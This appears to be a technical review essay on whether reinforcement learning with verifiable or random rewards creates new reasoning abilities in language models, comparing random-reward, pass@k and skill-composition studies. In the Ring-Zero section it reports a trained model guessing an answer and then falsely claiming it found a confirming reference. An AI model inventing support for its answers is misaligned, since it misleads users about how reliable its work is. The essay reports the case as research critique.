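If this account is right, a strong model should improve whichever family it belongs to. Chen and colleagues tested this on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's responses. Without the clip, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed around step 150 when the updates became too large. With the clip, it improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B had. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. On the AIME training problems, both the distilled Llama and QwQ-32B improved steadily early in training.

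They present this as evidence that the effect isn't specific to Qwen-Math or to contaminated models. The Llama result is good evidence that it isn't specific to Qwen-Math. QwQ-32B adds less, because Alibaba also made Qwen-Math.

Neither model is a base model, and both had learned to write long reasoning before the experiment began. The results therefore don't conflict with the earlier finding that random rewards fail on Llama base models, and Chen and colleagues accept that finding.

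The evidence on contamination is less clear. The paper's main text says that both the base model and the teacher of the distilled Llama show contamination on MATH-500, but an appendix describes Llama and QwQ as families with no reported contamination. If the main text is right, the Llama gain could still involve recall.

### Training two models on identical responses

If response accuracy determined the outcome, two models trained on the same responses with the same rewards should improve equally. Mao and colleagues tested this with two checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens later, early in mid-training.

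They wrote 1,000 arithmetic word problems from templates, in the style of GSM8K, and kept 200 for testing. Each checkpoint wrote four responses to each of 500 training questions. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets of responses, with the same coin tosses, and repeated the whole experiment 16 times. The training used no clip and no penalty for drifting from a reference model, and it changed only a small set of added weights. All the scores are percentages on the 200 test problems:

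| Wrote the responses | Trained on them | Start | Average gain | Best of 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more from either set. Both models were trained with the same mistakes rewarded, so the difference must come from the model being trained. The accuracy of the responses therefore can't be the whole explanation. This doesn't refute Chen and colleagues' theory, which concerns a model learning from its own responses. The gain of 13.7 points also came without clipping.

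The 4.5-point gain comes almost entirely from one run, which reached 80.0. Without it, the average gain would be 0.4 points. Nine of the 16 runs ended below their starting score. The 13.7-point gain is more dependable, since 13 of the 16 runs improved. Of the six statistical tests Mao and colleagues planned in advance, only one remained significant after they corrected for multiple tests. In that test, the mid-training checkpoint's score changed more, in either direction, when the responses came from the other checkpoint.

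The scoring rule matters even more. Some responses answer the question and then invent another, and the main scorer can pick up a number from the invented part. Mao and colleagues therefore also scored only the text before any new question. By that measure, the pretraining checkpoint started at 41.5% and the mid-training checkpoint at 14.5%. After training, the pretraining checkpoint fell to 28.8% or 21.2%, depending on which model's responses it had learned from, and the mid-training checkpoint rose to 38.4% or 39.3%. The two still respond differently to the same training, but the mid-training checkpoint only reaches roughly the pretraining checkpoint's starting accuracy.

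### Random tokens as training questions

Some of the improvement might come from the questions, since a model can learn from a prompt even when the reward is uninformative. Mao and colleagues took a later mid-training checkpoint, which scored 20.5%, and replaced the training questions with random tokens. In one condition, they kept the instruction to solve the mathematics problem, show the reasoning and give the answer on a marked last line. In another, they replaced the whole prompt with random tokens. They ran each condition 32 times with coin-toss rewards and always tested on real problems.

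The best run with the instruction reached 68.5%, while no run with random tokens alone exceeded 23% at any evaluation. Neither condition gave the model a problem to solve, so its accuracy on the training questions can't explain the difference.

The 68.5% score comes from the best of 32 seeds. The average final score with the instruction was 17.5%, slightly below the starting score. Four runs gained more than ten points, and eight ended at 5% or lower. The clearest effect of the instruction was to make the model's arithmetic easier to change. Scores rose or fell by more than ten points in 16 of the 32 runs with the instruction and in none of the runs without it.

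Training on real questions worked no better than training on random tokens. The original word problems gave an average of 14.0%, and 15 of 32 runs fell to 5% or lower. The highest average, 23.3%, came from the instruction followed by unrelated questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the random tokens excluded digits and words such as "answer" and "solve" only in the prompts without the instruction.

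They repeated the experiment with eight seeds on two models from other developers:

| Model | Start | Average with the instruction | Best with the instruction | Average with random tokens alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.3 | 50.8 | 91.5 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.5 | 16.6 | 64.0 | 19.6 |

Llama's average fell, although its best run showed a striking gain. For Qwen2.5-7B, the general model, four of eight runs gained more than ten points, and one ended at zero. The coin toss had produced no clear gain for this model on MATH-500.

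### Three stages of response to training

Mao and colleagues then trained 37 OLMo-2 checkpoints on the real word problems, once with correct rewards and once with coin tosses. They use the word reachability for how far a model can improve under a given kind of training, and they describe three stages:

- Dormant: neither reward helps. After 34 billion tokens, the average gains were 0.4 points with correct rewards and 0.5 with random ones.
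- Receptive: correct rewards help and random ones barely do. At the end of pretraining, the gains were 79.5 and 4.3 points.
- Autodidactic, or self-taught: random rewards also help. Early in mid-training, they produced an average gain of 26.8 points.

The middle stage is well supported. The model scored 3.5% at two checkpoints, after 462 billion and 839 billion tokens. After training with correct rewards, the best of four runs reached 8.5% from the earlier checkpoint and 55.0% from the later one, and the averages were 5.3% and 31.1%. A model's score before training therefore doesn't show how much it is ready to learn, which makes claims about emergence harder to judge.

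The evidence for the self-taught stage is much less stable. The 26.8-point gain came from four of eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. This was the largest average gain among the twelve mid-training checkpoints. The average gain exceeded ten points at only three and was negative at four. Across all twelve, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of about 3.7 points, slightly less than at the end of pretraining.

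The spread in accuracy between random-reward runs grew in mid-training. None of the 200 random-reward runs on pretraining checkpoints ended at 50% or higher, but 15 of the 96 on mid-training checkpoints did. Mao and colleagues plot the best run at each checkpoint, which makes a wider spread look like higher typical accuracy. They also ran eight seeds with random rewards and only four with correct ones, which gives random rewards more chances at a high maximum. They disclose this and report every run's score.

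All 15 successful runs scored below 50% under a stricter scorer that accepts an answer only on the marked last line, and 11 scored zero. The models produced correct numbers but did not put them where they were instructed to.

Large gains often didn't last, as one would expect from random drift. One run on the MMLU questions reached 86.0% at step 300 but ended at 22.5%. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave correct rewards for the first 50 steps and random ones for the remaining 450. All five runs improved early, but two fell from 78.5% and 90.5% at step 100 to 1.0% and 3.0% at the end.

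Results on other tasks and models broadly follow the same order. When the task was to look up invented facts, correct rewards worked well after only 462 billion tokens, long before they worked on arithmetic. In OLMo-3, random rewards helped late in mid-training, where four of eight runs gained more than ten points and the average rose from 30.0% to 47.7%. Random rewards did not help the smaller SmolLM2 at any checkpoint tested.

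OLMo-2's mid-training data contained GSM-style problems, including the GSM8K training set, so the model had recently been trained on the kind of question in the test, though not on the test problems themselves. Random rewards started to produce large gains at about the point where the model had been trained on many worked examples of the task. Qwen2.5-Math was in a similar position after training on a trillion tokens of mathematics.

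### What each explanation predicts

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, sets clipping, contamination and model strength side by side. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clip settings and models. The explanations do make different predictions, though, and several of them have failed at least one test:

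| Explanation | What it predicts | Results against it |
|---|---|---|
| The clip amplifies existing habits | No gains without the clip | Unclipped gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the distilled Llama and OLMo-2 |
| Training makes the model more confident | Gains when entropy falls | Gains while entropy rose, and no gain on hard problems while it fell |
| Stronger models lose less to wrong rewards | Larger gains for more accurate models | Two OLMo-2 checkpoints responded differently to identical responses and rewards |
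| The model recalls test answers | Gains only on questions it has seen | Gains on newly generated problems |
| Random training brings out dormant ability | Gains that depend on earlier training and on cues in the prompt | Average gains that come and go between neighbouring checkpoints |

Of the proposed explanations, the claim that the clip is necessary has the least support. In another experiment by Mao and colleagues, with groups of four responses, five of 15 random-reward runs gained more than ten points although the clip never affected any token. The clip may still affect how many runs succeed, because it lowers entropy and stops very large updates.

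Contamination could still explain particular scores, since random rewards did little on AIME 2025 or on the new arithmetic problems that Wu and colleagues generated. The OLMo-2 gains show that a random reward can help on problems the model can't have memorised, but the MATH-500 gains may have had a different cause. Memorisation and a familiar method could both contribute to the same score.

The dormant-ability account fits the widest range of results, partly because it rules out little. Mao and colleagues define the self-taught stage by the gain from random rewards, so the label can't also explain that gain. They acknowledge that the mechanism is unknown and may be something superficial, such as a more reliable way of producing answers. The account would be easier to test if researchers could use it to predict, from a checkpoint's training data and responses, whether random rewards will help.

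If the model changes because of noise, more noise should produce more large changes. Smaller groups make GRPO's random updates noisier. Mao and colleagues calculate that the variance is about 1.8 times as large for groups of four as for groups of eight. With groups of eight, none of 15 runs gained more than ten points, compared with the five of 15 above. But in an earlier search over 1,224 runs, the success rates were nearly the same, at 11.4% for groups of four and 10.9% for groups of eight.

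Researchers could settle much of this disagreement by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that started it, with coin-toss rewards. They would run at least 30 seeds with clipping and at least 30 without, then test the trained models on MATH-500 and on competition problems published after Qwen2.5-Math-7B's release. They would report the average and full spread of final scores, along with the untrained model's score with its best prompt.

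## Judging whether training produced a new ability

The results on Qwen2.5 invite a deflationary argument:

1. The base model already shows the behaviour before training.
2. Training with random rewards gives much of the same gain.
3. Therefore reinforcement learning only elicits what pretraining put there.

Both premises are roughly true of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, but they don't establish the conclusion.

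Saying that a model "shows" a behaviour leaves out how often it does so. Zhu and colleagues saw spontaneous reflection from Qwen2.5-1.5B in about 0.6% of cases. If training raised that to 60%, the behaviour would not be new, but it would be about a hundred times as common. In the strictest sense, every base model can already produce every solution, because the function that turns its scores into token probabilities never outputs exactly zero. So a claim that a behaviour already exists is informative only if it includes a number of samples.

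Training also samples far more responses than any test does. R1-Zero generated 32 × 16 × 10,400 responses, or about 5.3 million. A trick the base model uses once in 100,000 responses would appear about 50 times in that run, but would almost certainly not appear in a test with 1,000 samples.

The random-reward control can't show whether training produced a new ability either. Correct rewards did beat random ones on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, both on MATH-500 and on newly generated arithmetic, but they could still be eliciting an existing ability by selecting which of the model's existing solutions to strengthen.

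Both premises also rest mainly on results from Qwen models. On OLMo2-7B, correct rewards helped but random ones had no effect, so an argument based on random rewards doesn't apply to that model.

### Giving the base model a thousand tries

A base model that solves a problem once in 200 tries will usually seem unable to solve it if it gets only one try. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore gave base and trained models up to 1,024 tries at each problem and compared pass@k, the fraction of problems solved at least once in k tries. If reinforcement learning adds abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model still misses after many tries.

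They sampled $n$ responses to a problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random $k$ of them would include at least one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With four responses, one of them correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 50%. Averaging over problems gives the score for a test.

For mathematics, they used the Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models trained by Zeng and colleagues, a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model from Liu and colleagues, and DAPO-32B, another zero-RL model. They gave each base model the prompt used to train its RL version, with no worked examples. This puts the base model at a disadvantage, which makes the result more striking.

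The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every test as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva Math, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the models from Liu and colleagues and the DAPO team were nearly 30 points above their base models at k = 1, but the base models still overtook them. Code generation and mathematics with images showed the same pattern, although those runs started from models that had already been fine-tuned.

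An example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the base model solves question A in 10% of tries and question B in 2%, while the trained model solves A in 80% of tries and never solves B. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 40%. At k = 128, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, for an average of 96%, while the trained model's average is only 50%.

The trained models seem to have solved mostly problems that their starting models could already solve. On AIME 2024, the base Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a block of 51 programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed and failed four that the starting model had solved.

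Lucky guesses are a serious worry at this scale, because random guessing would find the correct AIME answer within 1,024 tries 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked for them in two ways. First, they removed the AIME problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, and the curves for the remaining 18 looked similar. Second, they read the correct responses to the hardest remaining problems. The base model had solved six that they could judge, and it gave at least one valid derivation for five of them. The trained model did so for four out of six.

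In their last test, they sampled 16 responses from the base model and 16 from the trained model for each of two AIME problems, then measured how predictable each response was to the base model. The trained model's responses were as predictable as the base model's own most typical ones. Results from two problems are weak support for the claim that all the reasoning paths of trained models already exist in the base model.

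Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR helps a model sample correct solutions more efficiently but does not extend its abilities beyond the base model's. In contrast, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was fine-tuned on a stronger model's responses, stayed well above its base model at every k.

### Objections to the pass@k result

The paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, according to the slides Yue and colleagues presented there, and many later papers respond to it. Some of the most useful evidence against its strong reading is in its own appendix. To compare algorithms, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-style problems from a set called Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others and on MATH-500:

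| Model | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

At step 150, the model solves slightly more of MATH-500 within 256 tries than the base model does. All six algorithms in the comparison show this gain, which ranges from one to six questions. On the Omni-MATH test, three of the six are level with the base model or marginally ahead. The clear loss comes later, with pass@256 down 5.2 points, or about 43 problems, by step 450. Each step used 128 questions, so by then the model had been through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times. The loss looks more like the result of training too long on too little data than a limit on what reinforcement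 learning can do.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) took the problems that the base model failed in all 256 tries and retested them after each pass through the training data. Some became solvable, mostly early on, but losses on other problems accumulated and lowered the total. Training only on the problems with the lowest success rate, 0 out of 8, raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on easier problems could lower it.

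Some of the newly solvable problems will have been solved by luck, though. If the base model solves a problem once in 500 tries on average, it has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and then a 40% chance of solving it in another 256 with no training. Any claim that training produced a new ability therefore needs a second batch of samples from the untrained model, to measure how many problems become solvable through resampling alone.

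Zeng and colleagues found no crossing for Mistral-Small-24B, a model that Yue and colleagues didn't test. On AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 combined, the trained model beat its base model by 13 to 30 points at every k they tried, up to 128. Its single-try accuracy also overtook the base model's pass@8. They take this as strong evidence that zero-RL does more than rerank the answers a model would give anyway. Yue and colleagues went up to k = 1,024 on these two tests, so the curves might still meet at some k above 128.

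Both results could be right if the effect depends on what the model already knows. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports from controlled experiments that reinforcement learning raises pass@128 above the base model's only when pretraining covered the task lightly and the training problems are at the model's "edge of competence", neither too easy nor too hard. Standard mathematics tests do not meet the first condition for most recent models. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes the current consensus in similar terms.

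A high pass@k at large k can be of little practical use, because someone with a thousand responses and no answer key still has to find the right one. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 1 in 100 tries to 80 in 100, pass@1024 barely changes, but a user who samples one response goes from usually failing to usually succeeding. Yue and colleagues say they use the metric to find the limits of a model's ability, not to measure its practical use. Quoting the paper as evidence that reinforcement learning adds nothing useful goes further than the paper does.

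### Four habits on Countdown

According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), it is still an open question which base models gain from reinforcement learning. One of the best attempts at an answer came early, in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025). Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown with identical settings, using PPO for 250 steps. Both models started at a similarly low score, but Qwen ended at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

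They suspected that the difference lay in four habits:

- Verification: checking an intermediate result against the goal.
- Backtracking: dropping an approach that isn't working.
- Subgoal setting: breaking the problem into smaller steps.
- Backward chaining: working back from the target, for instance by looking for a number that divides 75.

GPT-4o-mini labelled the habits in the models' responses. Before any training, Qwen2.5-3B showed all four much more often than Llama-3.2-3B, and more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which is over twenty times its size. The larger Llama showed more of the habits than the smaller one but still rarely backtracked.

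Gandhi and colleagues then taught Llama the habits before reinforcement learning. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write Countdown solutions that displayed particular combinations of habits, fine-tuned Llama on them, and repeated the same PPO training:

| What Llama-3.2-3B learned first | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 30% |
| Empty reasoning, or placeholder text as long as the real solutions | About 30 to 35% |
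| Solutions with backtracking, alone or with other habits | Large gains, up to Qwen's level or above |
| Solutions with all the habits but wrong answers | The same as with correct answers |

The placeholder runs rule out the idea that Llama only needed to write longer responses. More surprisingly, a search that tries combinations, rejects those that don't work and moves on, but ends in a wrong answer, is apparently as good a starting point as a successful one.

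In the run where fine-tuning had taught all the habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but suppressed subgoal setting and backward chaining. Qwen's habits changed too. Early in training it commented on its attempts, as in "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another without comment, so a count of verbal checks would fall.

This is good evidence for the elicitation account, within limits. Llama didn't pick up the habits by itself in 250 steps, and Gandhi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviour that already appears in successful responses. But the primed runs aren't zero-RL, and the priming examples were Countdown puzzles, so they taught the task along with the habits. To avoid teaching the task, the group continued Llama's pretraining on text that displays the habits, filtered from OpenWebMath,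 a public collection of mathematical web pages. Llama's improvement then matched Qwen's. Ordinary web text that displays the habits therefore seems able to supply much of what makes Qwen trainable.

### Zero-RL on other families

Zeng and colleagues got a different result with Llama, which came to verify its work much more often without priming. They used a larger Llama than Gandhi and colleagues did, trained it with GRPO, and used mathematics problems. Any of these differences could explain why the habits developed in their run and not in Gandhi and colleagues' run.

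The most convincing case of new behaviour is Mistral-Small-24B, in which verification and backtracking went from appearing in almost no responses to appearing in about half. In a printed example, the trained model substitutes its solution back into the original expression, sees that it fails, writes "let's try another possibility" and gets the right answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.6 to 70.6. This case has a measured starting rate, a large change in behaviour and a pass@k gap in the same model, a combination missing from most papers that claim emergence. The weak points are that the labels come from a language model, and that a rate near zero under one prompt doesn't prove the behaviour was absent.

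Fine-tuning a model before reinforcement learning can lower its final performance. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the same Mistral model on about 15,000 short, correct solutions for 100 or 500 steps before reinforcement learning. It performed better at the start of reinforcement learning than the model trained directly from the base, but worse at the end, and its responses showed less checking and backtracking. Longer fine-tuning did more harm. Training on short, clean solutions teaches a model to write that way, whereas Gandhi and colleagues' fine-tuning helped because their examples contained failed attempts and corrections.

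The difficulty of the training problems also matters. When Mistral-7B-v0.1 was trained on the hardest MATH problems, it rarely earned a reward, its responses grew longer and its accuracy did not improve. Qwen2.5-7B did better when trained on the same problems than on easy ones. A strict format rule could also make training fail. With a penalty of −1 for responses that missed the required format, Llama-3.1-8B mainly learned to follow the format and then collapsed. When a paper reports that training failed on a weaker model, the cause may simply be an unsuitable choice of problems or format rule.

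Pretraining can change how well a model learns from reinforcement learning without raising its starting score. The question-and-solution pairs that Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B lowered its starting score but raised its final one. Two of Mao and colleagues' OLMo-2 checkpoints had the same starting score but responded very differently to correct rewards. So a low score before reinforcement learning and a high score afterward don't show that reinforcement learning supplied the knowledge.

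### Skills that the model has to combine

The strongest evidence that training produced a new ability would be a task that the base model fails no matter how many attempts it gets, but can solve after reinforcement learning. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) comes closest. It uses Manufactoria-HAS, a family of synthetic problems with 742 for training and 100 for testing. The starting model fully solved none of them at pass@128, but after reinforcement learning in several stages, it solved all of them.

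If none of $n$ samples succeeds, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about $3/n$. If the test covered all 100 problems with 128 tries each, this puts the starting model's average success rate below 3/12,800, or about one in 4,300. Going from there to 100% is a large gain. However, the starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had already been through Alibaba's later training, so this isn't a zero-RL result. The starting model may also have had the skill already but used it so rarely that it would appear only in thousands of training samples.

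Other researchers have looked at whether models can combine skills they have learned separately. The results conflict:

- *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on two mathematical skills in isolation and tested them on problems that need both. The isolated skills improved, in one case from 13% by nearly 70 points. Combining them improved much less.
- *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. If the model's earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. If it hadn't, reinforcement learning brought no improvement at all, even though the model could do each link. The paper notes that this is in tension with an earlier result in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine its skills.
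- *Composition-RL* (2026) trained on pairs of linked problems and tested on chains of three. Accuracy for a 4B model was 69.4%, against 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and models up to 30B also gained.
- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, drew each Countdown solution as a tree of operations. After reinforcement learning, the model handled more numbers than it had trained on and tree shapes it hadn't met in training. It learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones.

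How often the base model already shows the skill matters in all of these studies. *OMEGA* reports low starting scores, so its results show that reinforcement learning can make a weak skill strong. *Composition-RL* compares two kinds of reinforcement learning, so its figures show that training on linked problems is better, but not what the untrained model could do. The tree shapes in Park and colleagues' study are new relative to the training data, but the base model may still write them occasionally. *Select and Improve* tests most directly whether training can produce a skill the base model lacks entirely, and finds that it can't, at least in that setting.

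Search agents, which look things up over several turns, are a natural place to expect new combinations. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) extends pass@k to count turns as well as tries. In one category of questions, the trained agent solved five that the base agent failed in 64 tries, and the base agent solved one that the trained agent failed. In those five, the base agent found the right first page but couldn't use it to write a good second search. The trained agent did so by copying the key name directly. This explanation is plausible, but six questions are very few. If each were equally likely to favour either agent, the trained agent would win at least five of the six 11% of the time.

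### A trillion parameters

The largest published claim of emergence comes from *Ring-Zero*, in which Tang, Cao and colleagues applied zero-RL to Ling-2.5-1T-Base, a trillion-parameter base model, and to a version with 104 billion parameters. The larger model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, and the smaller one scored 71.7% after 5,200. Size clearly helps, but that alone doesn't favour the view that training produced a new ability over the view that it elicited an existing one, because a larger base model also has more ability to elicit.

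Tang and colleagues repeated Yue and colleagues' test with 1,024 tries. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They interpret this as two phases, a "discovery" phase in which training unlocks patterns that were dormant after pretraining, and a "sharpening" phase in which the model becomes more reliable at using them. The result conflicts with that of Yue and colleagues, whose pass@256 fell, and fits the view that new problems become solvable mainly at the start of training. Some of the early rise could come from learning the answer format, since the reward also gave credit for correct tags. A base model that often fails to finish an answer in the required format will solve more problems within 1,024 tries once it learns to do so.

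The word "dormant" also implies that the ability existed before training. Tang and colleagues write that the pretrained model's knowledge forms "a rigid upper bound" and that reinforcement learning can't invent a proof technique missing from the pretraining data. This account of the limits is close to elicitation, though people cite the paper as evidence of emergence.

Tang and colleagues list five behaviours that appeared without special rewards: human-sounding asides, numbered steps, self-verification, trying several approaches, and what they call context anxiety, where the model abandons a long solution and guesses. They print at least one example of each, but they don't count how often the untrained model did the same things, and their main results table has no row for the untrained model. They suggest that asides such as "brain fart" and "nailed it" come from internet forums in the pretraining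 data.

One example also shows that an emergent behaviour isn't necessarily an ability. The problem asks for the number of triangles in a 10 × 10 grid with one diagonal drawn. The model stops counting, guesses 20, and then writes that it has found a reference confirming this, though the transcript shows no lookup. The right answer is 110, since each triangle is formed by the diagonal, one of the 11 horizontal lines, and one of the 10 vertical lines that don't cross that horizontal line on the diagonal.

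Tang and colleagues needed a hand-designed reward to get structured steps and self-verification from the 104B model, but the trillion-parameter model produced them without one. Counting both behaviours in the two base models before training would show whether the larger size helped training create them or whether the larger base model already produced them more often.

### Choosing a base model for a clean test

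Showing that training created a behaviour requires starting from a model without it, and new base models make this harder. The Qwen3.5 bases already write "wait", and so does OLMo-3 after mid-training. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) runs reinforcement learning directly on three 8B base models and lists their pretraining tokens as about 15 trillion for Apertus, 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1 and 36 trillion for Qwen3. These totals don't show whether a model saw reasoning traces, which may make up a tiny part of the text and appear near the end of pretraining.

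These are the main candidates from the experiments so far:

| Base model | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 at the end of pretraining | Public checkpoints; large gains from correct rewards on simple word problems, small ones from random rewards | Can already fix some planted errors; may need easy problems |
| OLMo-3 before mid-training | Almost never writes "wait"; later checkpoints available for comparison | Very weak at mathematics |
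| Mistral-Small-24B | Almost no checking or backtracking at the start, and clear gains | Expensive to train; one main study |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Few checking habits at the start | Sensitive to format rules and hard problems |
| Qwen2.5 | Comparable with most published work | Already rechecks; has seen many of the test questions |
| Qwen3.5 | Current | Already writes "wait" |

OLMo-2 at the end of pretraining is probably the best place to start. It can learn from a correct reward but improves little when the reward is only noise, and anyone can examine its earlier checkpoints to see when a behaviour first appears. Adding Mistral or Llama would show whether the finding is specific to one model family.

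To judge whether training produced a new ability, researchers should first define the behaviour, then sample the base model under several prompts, including one with no template, and report the rate and the number of samples. If the behaviour never appears in 3,000 responses, they can claim only that its rate was below about one in 1,000. They should also set aside a second batch of base-model samples to see how many "unsolvable" problems get solved by chance. The test problems should be generated after the model's release, and the experiment should include a comparison run with random rewards. Researchers should save checkpoints early, since new solutions seem to appear early and longer training can erase others. If the only available base model was trained on reasoning traces, the experiment can still measure how much more reliable training makes a behaviour, but it can't show where the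 behaviour came from.
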